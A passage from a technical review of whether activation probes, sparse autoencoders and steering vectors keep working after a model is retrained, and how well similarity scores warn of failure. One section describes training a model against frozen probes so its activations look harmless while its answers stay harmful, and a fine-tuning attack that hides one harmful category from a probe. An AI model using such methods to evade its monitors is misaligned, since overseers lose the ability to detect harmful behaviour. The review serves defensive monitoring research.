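A guardrail can pass or fail depending on which token it reads. A team testing a similarity trigger therefore can't assume that a label such as "damaged update" for one tool also applies to another tool on the same model.

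### Large movements that miss the probe

Shire and Kim ran a more controlled experiment that compares the size of a movement with its direction. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B with LoRA on Alpaca, a general instruction set, and on two safety datasets. One of the safety sets contained some of the evaluation prompts, so the clean comparison is between Alpaca and the other safety set, PKU-SafeRLHF.

Two quantities were measured at layer 12. The first was the distance the average benign activation moved, in units of each dimension's standard deviation before retraining, and the second was the cosine between this shift and the probe's direction. Multiplying the distance by the cosine gives the part of the shift that changes the probe's scores.

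| Fine-tuning set and steps | Length of the shift | Cosine with the probe | Shift along the probe | Typical error in false-positive rate, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 25 | 28.9 | −0.001 | −0.04 | 1.6 times |
| Alpaca, 100 | 17.5 | −0.001 | −0.02 | 1.4 times |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 25 | 51.2 | 0.041 | 2.1 | 10.4 times |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 100 | 22.3 | 0.035 | 0.8 | 4.6 times |

After 25 steps on Alpaca, the activations had moved further than after 100 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, yet the guardrail's typical error was about a third as large. Even in the worst row, the shift is about 88 degrees from the probe's direction, so nearly all of it has no effect on the scores. The cosines for the safety data are small but about three times what a random direction would give in 4,096 dimensions.

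A measure of the whole movement, such as the root-mean-square shift, would rank the Alpaca run after 25 steps above the PKU-SafeRLHF run after 100. CKA discards any part of the shift that the harmful prompts share. A measure must account for the probe's direction to rank the two runs correctly.

The error was largest at 25 steps in all three datasets, although Shire and Kim had predicted that it would grow with more training. Each dataset had only one training run, so this may not hold in general, but it gives teams no reason to skip the recheck after a short fine-tune.

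### How much of the drift is rotation

Duan's fresh probes showed that the safety signal usually survives an update, but the direction that carries it changes. Dingeto (2026) examined what kind of change this is in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, though drift is a side finding in a paper mostly about tools that describe activations in sentences. Dingeto fitted probes to a model, froze them, and kept training the model. Within 1,500 more steps, the probes had fallen to near chance in all three runs.

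The new activations still contained the information the probes detect. Dingeto ran the same inputs through both versions of the model and used about 7,000 pairs of activations to fit an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant shift. Applying this map to the new activations restored the probes' original performance without any labels.

Dingeto then restricted the map to see which part of it recovered the lost accuracy. A correction limited to one or four directions recovered almost none, and a pure rotation recovered about half. Recovering nearly all of it required a correction that also stretches and mixes 16 to 64 directions.

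CKA is invariant to rotation, so it could detect only the stretching and mixing, and it may give them little weight. PWCCA, with weights taken from the old model, might miss nearly everything that broke the probes, because an invertible linear map may be able to undo those changes. Dingeto reports no CKA values, so we can't compare them with the probes' drop to chance.

Recovering half the accuracy doesn't mean that rotation caused half the damage, because the effects don't simply add up. For example, take a probe whose harmful and benign prompts lie three standard deviations apart on average along its direction, with equal spread and no difference between the groups along every other direction. Its threshold flags 1% of benign prompts. If retraining rotates the activations about the midpoint between the two groups, the frozen probe behaves as follows:

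| Angle between the old and new directions | CKA | AUROC | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| 35° | 1 | 0.96 | 2% | 66% |
| 45° | 1 | 0.93 | 3% | 59% |
| 60° | 1 | 0.86 | 6% | 47% |
| 90° | 1 | 0.50 | 20% | 20% |

Tsatsos reports that probes can transfer despite rotation in distilled models. The study judged those probes by AUROC, which depends only on how a probe ranks examples. A moderate rotation barely affects that ranking, which may explain the transfer. According to Shire and Kim's summary, the study also found that the angle between two models' safety directions is a poor guide to whether a probe works, and that probes at their default threshold flagged more harmless prompts that sound harmful.

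Dingeto's figure of one half comes from three comparisons, only one of which compares earlier and later checkpoints of the same model. The other two compare models trained from different random seeds, whose orientations differ by chance. The models also appear to be the small synthetic ones used in much of the paper, which have eight layers and 256 activation dimensions and are trained on templated stories. A large language model's activations may rotate much less during a light fine-tune. A team with stored activations can still use the method by fitting a rotation and a full affine map to its own models and comparing how well each restores the probe.

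### When the probe is the training target

In all the experiments so far, the probe fails as a side effect of training for something else. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) instead studies what happens when a developer trains a model to lower the probe's score, hoping that a model whose activations no longer look harmful will stop behaving harmfully.

At each step, the model writes answers to prompts, and one or more probes score the activation h of every token in them. With a score z(h) above 0 meaning harmful, each probe contributes

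max(0, 1 + z(h))

to the quantity that training minimises. The contribution disappears once the score is −1 or lower. A second term penalises changes to the model's outputs on ordinary requests.

Besides frozen probes, the experiments include updated probes, which continue training on the changed model after each step, and retrained probes, which start training from scratch each time.

Frozen probes failed quickly. The model's activations moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary while its answers stayed harmful, so the probe wrongly classified them as harmless. With continuously updated probes, the answers became much less harmful and performance on general benchmarks stayed about the same. A single linear probe and a set of 16 non-linear ones behaved similarly, so using more complex frozen probes did not prevent the failure. These harmfulness tests used a Mistral 7B model and a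 Llama 3 8B model whose refusals had been removed. In a separate test, using updated probes made Qwen3 14B more honest.

After the model was trained with updated probes, a freshly fitted probe could still detect harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as one fitted to the original model, so the information was still present, as in Duan's results. Updating the probes required no new labels, because the researchers ran the same 750 harmful and 750 benign answers through the changed model each time.

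Similarity measures have particular difficulty detecting this kind of training. The smallest movement that changes a linear probe's score by a given amount is straight along its weight vector w, and the penalty on output changes discourages larger movements. In the layer with one direction of variance 10 and 99 directions of variance 1, suppose training moves the harmful prompts three standard deviations along a small direction, until they overlap with the benign ones. The frozen probe's AUROC falls to 0.5, but CKA is still 0.977 if half the reference prompts are harmful, and 0.9998 if only 5 in 1,000 are. The study doesn't report CKA, so these figures are calculated for an idealised case.

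Shire and Kim produced an attack of this type by fine-tuning Mistral 7B Instruct to lower a frozen probe's scores on one category of harmful prompts while leaving all other scores unchanged. For one of the three categories they tried, the attack succeeded in three of five runs. In those runs, detection of that category fell by at least 10 percentage points, while the model's outputs on benign prompts differed from those of an ordinary update no more than ordinary updates differ from one another.

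If a probe's score was part of a model's training objective, the team should recheck the probe even if the activations look very similar before and after retraining. The probe can also have influenced training indirectly, for instance if the developer used its scores to filter the training data or to reward answers, so the team needs to know how the training signal was produced.

### What each study counts as a failure

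The studies agree that a frozen probe can fail while the information it was trained to find stays in the model. Duan's refitted probes show this, as do Dingeto's affine maps and the fresh probes fitted after a model was trained against a probe. When Shire and Kim refitted their probes on the updated models, AUROC barely changed (a median gain of 0.002).

The studies define failure differently. Duan counts a loss of ranking as failure, while Shire and Kim count a false-positive rate that doubles or halves at a fixed threshold. Dingeto reports probes that fall to chance, a far more severe outcome than either. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a frozen probe fails when its score improves but the model's behaviour does not. Nobody can detect this from the activations alone, because someone has to judge the model's answers.

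These criteria are not interchangeable. Shire and Kim compared the largest fall in AUROC at any layer with the largest change in the false-positive rate and found a rank correlation of only 0.43 across ten cases. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, the correlation was 0.37, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.67. Duan's AUROC criteria flagged about 2% of the combinations whose false-positive rate had doubled or halved. In the rotation example, the guardrail fails Shire and Kim's test at about 35 degrees and Duan's at about 45.

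The same release can also pass under one criterion and fail under another. Shire and Kim cite Das and Fioretto, who moved probes from Qwen2.5 7B to its instruct version and found lower accuracy at most layers. On the same pair of models, the false-positive rate of Shire and Kim's guardrail stayed within a factor of two of its old value, and its AUROC rose slightly. The two studies also used different probes and data, so the criterion isn't the only possible reason for the different results.

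Even on AUROC alone, the median change after LoRA fine-tuning was about four times as large in Duan's staleness study (−0.037) as in Shire and Kim's (−0.009). Shire and Kim say they can't explain the gap. It may come from which tokens the probe reads, since Duan used the last token and Shire and Kim averaged over the prompt. When Shire and Kim switched to the last token, OLMo's change in AUROC went from a gain of 0.003 to a loss of 0.048, just short of Duan's cut-off. If so, a similarity threshold tuned on averaged activations could be much too lax for a probe that reads a single token.

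## Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors after fine-tuning

A probe produces one score per prompt, so a team can summarize its performance with an AUROC and a false-positive rate. A sparse autoencoder has thousands of latents and no single task, so evaluating it on a new model takes several measures, which can give conflicting results.

### Measuring an SAE's health

The most common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

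FVU = E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

Here ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation h, h̄ is the average activation, and E is an average over tokens. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and always guessing the average activation gives an FVU of 1.

FVU counts all errors of the same size equally, although the model may depend on some directions far more than others. Another measure therefore puts ĥ in place of h while the model runs and records how much worse the model predicts the next token. Let L_clean be the normal prediction loss, L_SAE the loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero the loss with zeros in place of the activations. Then

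loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_clean).

Replacing activations with zeros raises the loss so much that the share of loss recovered is usually high. With L_clean at 1.5 and L_zero at 10.5, an SAE that recovers 98% of the loss still raises it 0.18 above L_clean. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the increase in loss instead, which is easier to interpret.

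A low prediction loss doesn't show that the latents stand for anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with baselines whose dictionary directions were frozen rather than learned. The baselines matched the trained SAEs on prediction loss but explained only 27% to 43% of the variance, compared with 81% for the trained SAEs.

A latent's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it is active. The sum of these rates over all latents is the average number of latents active per token. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* reports this average alongside FVU for Google's SAE, applied unchanged to pruned versions of Gemma 3 1B. One pruning method deletes the smallest weights, and the other, Wanda, also considers the size of the activations each weight multiplies.

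| Version of Gemma 3 1B | FVU | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| Half the weights deleted, smallest first | 0.077 | 4.5 |
| Half the weights deleted by Wanda | 0.024 | 11.0 |

In the middle row, the SAE still explains 92% of the variance but has fewer than half as many active latents. A team that looked only at FVU might not notice this drop.

Identifying latents that became less active after fine-tuning requires the old model's firing rates. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on activations from both a model and its fine-tuned version. Eight of the 20 latents that changed most had become less active, and none of those eight was among the 20 most active latents in the new model.

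Firing rates don't show whether a latent's label still fits. Researchers can check by rereading the texts that activate the latent, but sparse probing takes less work. In sparse probing, they fit a probe for a known concept using only the few most informative latents. If the probe's accuracy falls, the concept has spread over more latents. But if they choose the latents again on the new model, the probe can succeed with different ones, and the old labels may still be wrong.

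### High activation cosine, changed latents

In the experiment with frozen SAEs, Chopra fine-tuned a separate copy of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B for each of four tasks. Three copies received 2,000 training examples each, and the tool-calling copy received 50. The table gives the average cosines at the end of training for activations and for latents from the largest dictionary.

| Fine-tuning task | Layer 7: activations, latents | Layer 13: activations, latents | Layer 22: activations, latents |
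|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference (MultiNLI) | 0.996, 0.874 | 0.992, 0.830 | 0.960, 0.557 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.996, 0.894 | 0.993, 0.909 | 0.968, 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 0.998, 0.898 | 0.996, 0.883 | 0.980, 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999, 0.949 | 0.995, 0.957 | 0.976, 0.873 |

(The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for the lowest latent cosine, but its table of results gives 0.557.)

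The activation cosine is somewhat informative, since both columns are lowest at layer 22, but it is less reliable for comparing tasks. At that layer, tool-calling training moved the activations slightly more than refusal training did, but changed the latents much less.

There are several reasons to be careful about treating these figures, as Chopra does, as a real change in what the model represents.

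The activation cosine is uncentred, so a large average activation that both models share pushes it towards 1. Suppose this average accounts for a share μ of the squared length of a typical activation and stays where it was during fine-tuning. If r is the cosine after centring, then

raw cosine ≈ μ + (1 − μ)r.

A raw cosine of 0.96 means r = 0.92 if μ is 0.5, but only 0.60 if μ is 0.9. If μ is 0.9, the centred activations have changed about as much as the latents, so there is little difference between them left to explain. Chopra doesn't report the size of the average activation, but centring lowered the cosine considerably in the earlier padding experiment on Gemma 2 2B. The comparison between the cosine and the latents may also be uneven, because the SAE's encoder subtracts a learned constant vector before computing the latents. If that vector is close to the average activation, the latents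 depend on centred activations while the cosine uses uncentred ones.

Very small changes in activations can also switch latents near their cutoffs on or off. For example, a sparse autoencoder might have 14 latents with perpendicular directions and a cutoff of 1. On the old model, ten have an input of 1.02 and are on, while four have an input of 0.98 and are off. Fine-tuning lowers four of the ten to 0.98 and raises the four that were off to 1.02. The cosine between the old and new activations is 0.9996, but the cosine between the old and new latents is only 0.6, because six of the ten originally active latents are still on.

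I chose these numbers to make the effect as large as possible, and real latents are unlikely to be this close to their cutoffs. To find out how much flipping contributes, the team can run a noise baseline, moving each old activation the same distance as fine-tuning did but in a random direction, then recomputing the latents. If their cosine also falls to about 0.56, the drop is little evidence of an effect specific to fine-tuning.

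Chopra gives no such baseline. The closest experiment moves old activations along the main directions of the fine-tuning change and counts the latents that switch on or off, but it compares those directions only with one another, not with random ones.

A placebo fine-tune would instead control for the changes that any training would cause. Ciaperoni and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5 0.5B on harmful medical advice and another on correct advice, with identical settings. Only the first became significantly less likely to recommend urgent care when it was needed. Running a frozen SAE on both copies would separate the latents that change with the harmful advice from those that change with any medical training.

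The set of active latents can change even when the SAE is working properly. If a model has learned to refuse harmful requests, for example, its refusal latents should respond differently. Chopra reports neither FVU nor loss recovered, so the results can't show whether the reconstructions got worse. The consequences also depend on how a team uses the latents. Latents that repeatedly cross a low cutoff would hardly affect Anthropic's monitor, which reacts only to unusually strong activations, but they could badly distort a tool that counts how often each latent fires.

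### Why SAEs often transfer

Earlier results were more reassuring. In 2024, researchers took an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral 7B and applied it to the chat version. It recovered 98.9% of the loss, compared with 99.0% for an SAE trained on the chat model. The gap in variance explained was wider, at 61% against 69%. These figures exclude tokens with unusually large activation norms, which made up fewer than 1% of the total and which the transferred SAE reconstructed very badly.

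The SAEs for a small Qwen model also transferred, but those for the original Gemma 2B did not. Its base and chat versions had unusually different weights. In a later test on a version of Gemma 2B fine-tuned to write Python, the average activation cosine was only 0.66, and substituting the base SAE's reconstruction raised the loss by 4.2. For a Mistral model fine-tuned on mathematics, the cosine was close to 1 and the loss rose by 0.16. A crude similarity measurement would have identified the Gemma failure, but these are only two models, and the failure was very obvious.

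Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mostly keeps the features a model already has and changes when they are active, so the old SAE dictionary still describes the new activations. They think similarity between the old and new activations only partly explains why SAEs transfer.

Galichin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each. Switching from ordinary web text to chat logs, with the base model unchanged, raised the fraction of variance unexplained by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. Most of the deterioration therefore came from the text, and a team that changes the model and the text together could easily blame fine-tuning for it. The Qwen SAEs barely deteriorated, which the researchers attribute to the amount of conversation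 in Qwen's original training data.

They then ran base and chat models on identical text and picked out the tokens whose activations had a cosine below 0.9. These made up about 13% of tokens at the early and late layers and 17% at the middle one. For these tokens they computed

ER = ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² / ‖h_chat − h_base‖²,

which compares the SAE's error with the distance between the two models' activations. It came out between 0.3 and 0.7, so the old SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation was. The latents themselves were quite different. Each SAE keeps the 100 largest latents for each token, and the overlap between the two models works out at between 18 and 67 of the 100.

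This is decent evidence that the old dictionary covers much of what changed. But a ratio below 1 is fairly easy to reach, since Galichin and colleagues selected tokens for which the base activation was a poor match. As in Chopra's study, the overlap also lacks a noise baseline. Some of the replaced latents may have been near the bottom of the top 100, where a small change is enough to push one out.

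Their case study on refusal is more useful to a team that relies on particular latents. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuses harmful requests, but the base version doesn't. Galichin and colleagues took the difference between the chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts as the true refusal direction. They also chose the 64 latents that responded most selectively to harmful prompts, once using the base model and once using the chat model. From each set, they built the combination of dictionary directions that best matched the true direction, then used it to intervene on the chat model.

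| Model used to choose the latents | Cosine with the true direction | Safe answers to harmful prompts after removing the combination | Harmless prompts refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |
| Chat | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |

Only five latents appeared in both sets. A team monitoring the chat model with the latents that respond to harmful requests in the base model would therefore have missed nearly all the latents that best separate harmful from harmless prompts in the chat model. The dictionary would still have reconstructed the activations well.

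Part of this difference could come from the prompts, which were in a plain format for the base model and in a chat template for the chat model, so the activations came from different tokens. The base model's best combination of latents may also have failed to control refusal just because it was further from the true direction. Its cosine with that direction never exceeded 0.34, while combinations of the chat model's latents controlled refusal well only with 32 or more latents, when their cosine reached 0.44.

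### Reconstruction does not track the latents' usefulness

Galichin and colleagues studied a single step, from base model to chat model. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) followed two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, through five rounds in which each new version trained only on text written by the previous one. A control version of each model received the same amount of training on real text. By the fifth round, perplexity on real text (a measure of prediction error) was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

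Compared with the control, the frozen SAEs grew steadily worse in variance explained, reconstruction error and the number of active latents. Gupte and colleagues then continued training the SAEs on each new version, which closed most of the reconstruction gap with the control.

In Pythia, however, probes restricted to the one, two or five best latents still did worse than on the control, while probes using all the latents did about as well. The information was still present but had spread over more latents, so each one predicted the concept less well. Checking only the retrained SAE's reconstruction would not have revealed this.

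In Gemma, the reconstruction gap was small at layer 5, moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19. But the damage to sparse probing was clearest at layer 12 and fluctuated without a trend at layer 19. A trigger based on reconstruction would have flagged layer 19 first, although the labels there may have been no worse.

Each line of models had only one training run, so some of these results may be due to chance. Gupte and colleagues also subtract the control's results, which removes any staleness that ordinary continued training causes, though a team would have to deal with that staleness too.

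They explain how reconstruction and usefulness can come apart with a simplified linear autoencoder. It keeps the k directions along which activations vary most and drops the rest, so its reconstruction is Ph, where P projects onto those directions. If W holds the k directions as columns, then P = WWᵀ. Replacing W with WQ, where Q is any rotation, gives

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ,

which leaves every reconstruction the same. But each latent is now a mixture of the old ones. A probe that uses all the latents can undo the mixing, and a probe that uses one latent cannot.

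Like CKA, reconstruction error in this simple case does not detect when retraining rotates the activations within the k directions. The error stays the same even though the frozen latents take on new values. This is less of a problem for a real SAE, because it can use only a few latents per token and rotated activations would usually need more. Gupte and colleagues present the argument as showing that such damage can happen, not that it must.

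The same kind of mathematics gives one of the few guarantees available for a similarity reading. Lim and colleagues compare M_old and M_new, the average products hhᵀ of two sets of activations (like a covariance table, but uncentred). If Π_old and Π_new project onto the r strongest directions of each, then

‖Π_new − Π_old‖ ≤ (2/γ) ‖M_new − M_old‖,

where γ is the gap between the r-th and the next eigenvalue of M_old. The distance on the left in turn limits the extra reconstruction error that comes from using the old directions. Lim and colleagues derived this for one model receiving unfamiliar inputs, but the algebra applies equally to a model before and after retraining. A small enough change in this activation statistic therefore guarantees that the old directions still capture the new activations nearly as well as possible.

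The guarantee depends on γ, which can be very small. For the earlier layer with one direction of variance 10 and 99 directions of variance 1, assuming its average activation is zero, the gap is 9 when r = 1. For any r from 2 to 99 the gap is 0, so there is no guarantee.

It also covers only reconstruction. Lim and colleagues rotated the dictionary of a tool closely related to an SAE until it lined up perfectly with the new activations, which reduced the distance from 7.63 to 0. To test whether the latents mattered to the model's output, they then deleted the 32 most important latents for each input and measured how far the output fell. The score dropped from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting the dictionary's individual directions as well raised the score to 0.96, although it increased the distance to 1.59.

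*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports both CKA and SAE results for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It compares two ways of keeping a fine-tuned version close to the original. One penalises the overall size of the change, and the other penalises switching latents on or off. CKA with the original was about 1.0 for both, and FVU was at most 0.25, but the second method preserved more of the original latents. High CKA is unsurprising because both methods are designed to limit change, but it would not have helped anyone choose the version that kept more of the original latents in use.

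### Steering vectors

Retraining can make a steering vector less effective in two ways. First, if the new model represents the concept at an angle θ to the old vector, only a share cos θ of the push goes in the right direction. At 60 degrees that is half. Doubling the strength restores the intended push, but the push in unrelated directions is then 1.7 times as large. Second, if retraining scales up all the activations, which does not affect CKA, a vector of fixed length is relatively weaker.

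In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on the pooled activations of Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct and its later checkpoints from reinforcement learning on mathematics. Only about ten latents changed much, and those that became stronger mostly marked formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the edges of equations. When Du and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened latents to the starting model at layer 27, the effect grew with steering strength up to a setting of 10 and then declined.

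| Model | Correct answer in the required format | Required format used |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Starting model, steered at strength 10 | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% |

The share of correct answers regardless of format changed only modestly, so directions strengthened by training can have much the same effect in the model as it was before training. This is encouraging for transfer, but it shows transfer back to the earlier model, while a team needs its existing tools to work on the retrained one. The SAE was also trained on activations from every checkpoint, so it wasn't a frozen tool.

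In their medical models, Ciaperoni and colleagues replaced the harmful model's activations at the third-to-last layer with those of the original model while it generated answers. This raised the rate at which it recommended urgent care by 11.8 percentage points, while the same replacement at an early layer had no significant effect. The fine-tuned model's last two layers could evidently still use activations in the original model's coordinates, which a transferred steering vector also requires. The evidence is limited, however, because only two layers came after the replacement and the fine-tuning was light.

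The third-to-last layer was also where CKA between the original and harmful models was lowest. In this case CKA located a layer that mattered to the behaviour, although Ciaperoni and colleagues stress that CKA alone could not have shown this without the intervention. When they steered the harmful model at the same layer, its advice became safer. However, they had fitted the steering vector to the harmful model's own activations, so the result doesn't show whether a vector fitted before fine-tuning would have worked.

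Galichin and colleagues come closest to testing an old vector on a new model, because they used latents chosen on the base model to intervene on the chat model. However, they fitted the combination of latents to the chat model's refusal direction, which a team with only the base model would not have.

None of these experiments tests a base model's steering vector, unchanged, on a fine-tuned descendant and reports both the outcome and a similarity score. They therefore provide no basis for choosing a CKA or cosine threshold above which an old steering vector is safe to reuse.

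## How the measures compare as alarms

A useful alarm fires before a tool fails and stays silent otherwise. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of similarity measures on both counts. Raju recommends a new measure as the main monitor for deployed language models because it registers about twice as much drift as CKA and raises about a sixth as many false alarms as Procrustes distance.

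### The drift score and the 23 pairs

Raju calls the measure Shesha. Its basic form needs only one model. It splits the activation dimensions at random into two halves, computes the cosine distance between every pair of prompts in each half, and correlates the two lists of distances by rank. The average over 30 splits shows how far different dimensions agree about which prompts are alike. To compare two models, though, Raju uses another formula,

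drift = 1 − ρ(D_old, D_new),

where D_old and D_new list the cosine distances between prompts under each model, computed from all the dimensions, and ρ is the Spearman correlation.

Raju applied this to 23 pairs of models with 0.14 to 7 billion parameters. Nearly every pair was a base model and its instruct version. Raju ran each model on 50 prompts each of facts, descriptions, instructions and small talk, and averaged the final-layer activations over tokens.

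| Pair | Shesha drift | CKA drift (1 − debiased CKA) | Procrustes drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 23 | 25.1% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.9% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.1% | 6.3% | 13.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 18.5% | 6.5% | 14.1% |
| BLOOM 560M | 35.5% | 31.6% | 23.1% |
| Pythia 1B | 10.6% | 3.5% | 2.6% |

On average, the new score is 1.96 times the CKA drift. The ratio is 5.2 for the Llama family and 1.1 for BLOOM. It is higher on factual prompts (2.37) than on instructions (1.44). Raju concludes that instruction tuning reorganises activations in ways that CKA underestimates.

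The Pythia pair doesn't belong in the comparison because its second model is a separate training run on deduplicated text, not an instruct version of the first. The pair still has the lowest CKA drift of all 23, although there is little reason to expect a frozen probe to transfer between separately trained models.

Procrustes drift is below CKA drift in all 11 pairs up to 1.1 billion parameters and above it in all 12 larger pairs. The two Llama pairs have almost the same drift on the other two measures, but their Procrustes drift differs by a factor of three. The paper doesn't explain this, and a switch with no exceptions suggests that the calculation may have changed partway through.

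### Twice the reading is not twice the sensitivity

The two scores have different scales, so a larger number doesn't show that a measure detects more. In Raju's own test, which added Gaussian noise to 16 language models at nine levels, the new score was 1.5 to 1.7 times the CKA drift at every level. A ratio of about 1.6 can therefore arise without instruction tuning, and 1.96 is only somewhat higher.

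The rankings of the pairs are more informative. The rank correlation between the Shesha and CKA columns is about 0.76, so the two measures order the pairs similarly by how much the models changed. The main exception is Llama, whose 1B pair has the fifth-highest drift on Shesha but only the fifteenth-highest on CKA.

The most damaging update in Shire and Kim's experiments does not stand out in either ranking. Going from Mistral 7B v0.1 to its instruct version raised their frozen guardrail's false-positive rate seventeenfold, but 15 of the other 22 pairs drifted more on both Shesha and CKA. A team that rechecked its tools in order of drift would have reached this pair late. However, Shire and Kim used different prompts and a different layer, and nobody has tested guardrails on most of the other pairs.

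Raju names rotation as the cause of the extra sensitivity. The feature-split form of Shesha responds to rotations, which CKA and Procrustes distance ignore, because a rotation moves information between dimensions and so between the two halves of the split. But the drift formula doesn't split the dimensions. It is RSA with cosine distance, and a rotation leaves every cosine distance between full activation vectors unchanged, as Raju states in *Geometric Stability*, so the drift score doesn't change either.

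In the four-point example, swapping the axes gives a drift of exactly 0, although the frozen probe's AUROC falls to 0.5. Adding (0, 3) to every point gives a drift of 0.26. The stretch gives the highest drift, 0.5, but it is the only one of the three changes after which the guardrail still works.

Cosine distance has one advantage over CKA. It registers a shift common to all prompts, because it depends on where the origin is and its formula doesn't centre the activations. This could also explain part of the Llama gap. Raju applied a chat template wherever a model had one, so in some pairs the instruct model may have received extra text. Template text adds a similar vector to every prompt's average, and CKA's centring removes most of it.

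### Early warning and false alarms

For the early-warning test, Raju added noise at 51 levels to 26 sentence-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Each measure raised an alarm when its drift reached 5%. Shesha fired before CKA in 19 models and at the same level in the other seven. These are some of the average readings:

| Noise level | Fall in accuracy | Shesha | CKA | Procrustes |
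|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.076 |
| 0.10 | 0.4% | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.154 |
| 0.20 | 2.8% | 0.208 | 0.171 | 0.315 |
| 0.30 | 9.4% | 0.488 | 0.411 | 0.484 |
| 0.50 | 22.5% | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.716 |

Shesha triggers at a lower noise level than CKA because a 5% cut-off is stricter on Shesha's scale. On these averages, a CKA cut-off of about 3.6% would trigger at the same noise level as a Shesha cut-off of 5%.

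The false-alarm result has the same weakness. Raju perturbed language models with LoRA add-ons of various sizes and counted an alarm as false if accuracy had fallen by less than 1%. According to the paper's text, Procrustes distance raised false alarms in 44% of these cases, compared with 7.3% for both Shesha and CKA. By these figures, Shesha has no advantage over CKA. A figure caption gives different rates, 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for Shesha. Procrustes's rate is about six times Shesha's either way, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

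Raju attributes the Procrustes result to small disturbances adding up across many low-variance directions, but the table suggests a simpler explanation. When the noise doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, the Procrustes reading also doubles, while the other two grow more than fourfold. At very low noise, a measure that grows in proportion to the noise will be far higher than one that grows with its square. The order can reverse when the noise is large, as it does in the last row. For the smallest LoRA add-ons, Procrustes drift was 1.50% and Shesha drift was 0.04%, so applying the same cut-off to both will produce many more alarms from Procrustes.

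Most of the difference between the measures disappears when they are compared without a fixed cut-off. In the LoRA test, the AUROC for telling damaged models from undamaged ones was 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. With cut-offs that allowed 5% false alarms, Shesha caught 90.2% of the damaged cases and Procrustes caught 85.4%. If there were 41 damaged cases, the smallest number that fits both percentages, the gap would be two cases. Raju doesn't report CKA's detection rate at that false alarm level.

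Scale also matters for quantisation. The paper reports Shesha drift of 0.74% for 8-bit weights and 3.6% for 4-bit weights in its main text, but 2.1% and 6.2% in an appendix table. An alarm set at 5% would fire on 4-bit models only if the appendix figures are right. Duan's frozen probes rarely went stale after quantisation, so most of those alarms would be false for a team with similar probes.

### What the accuracy figures measure

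All three measures tracked the loss of accuracy closely. Their rank correlations were 0.927 for Shesha, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes on the embedding models, and between 0.903 and 0.915 on 15 language models. Raju reads this as evidence that geometric drift reliably predicts a loss of function. But unlike in retraining, a single variable, the amount of noise, was controlled by the experimenter and both raised the drift and lowered the accuracy. Almost any quantity that grows steadily with the noise would therefore have scored well.

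Raju also measured the accuracy with classifiers refitted at every noise level, using five-fold cross-validation. Fresh probes typically recovered nearly all the AUROC that Duan's stale probes had lost. Under Raju's test, many of those updates would therefore have counted as undamaged, and any alarm about them as false.

Even a fresh classifier's accuracy depends on how it is fitted. Tonmoy (2026), in *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, fitted two classifiers to identical embeddings of banking questions. One used 2,000 examples and a fixed penalty on large weights and reached 63.5% accuracy, while the other used 10,000 examples and a penalty chosen by cross-validation and reached 92.05%. During fine-tuning, the weaker classifier improved by 14.6 points and the stronger one stayed flat, so a team using the weaker one would have seen a change in the model that wasn't there.

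### Predicting whether a model can be steered

The other half of *The Geometric Canary* is about which models can be steered. Raju fitted a classifier to each model's embeddings, shifted the embeddings along the classifier's weight vector by up to two units in either direction, and recorded the largest drop in the classifier's accuracy. The tests covered 69 embedding models on synthetic sentences about sentiment and 35 on each of two standard datasets, SST-2 (sentiment) and MNLI (logical inference).

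The version of Shesha that uses labels measures how strongly the distances between texts correlate with whether they share a label. It predicted the falls very well, with rank correlations of 0.894, 0.962 and 0.974. An older measure of how well the classes separate did nearly as well, at 0.885 to 0.952, though the Shesha version still had a partial correlation of at least 0.62 after Raju controlled for separation. The feature-split version, which uses no labels, reached 0.77 on the synthetic sentences but only 0.10 on SST-2. For MNLI, the paper reports 0.35 in the text but 0.22 in a table.

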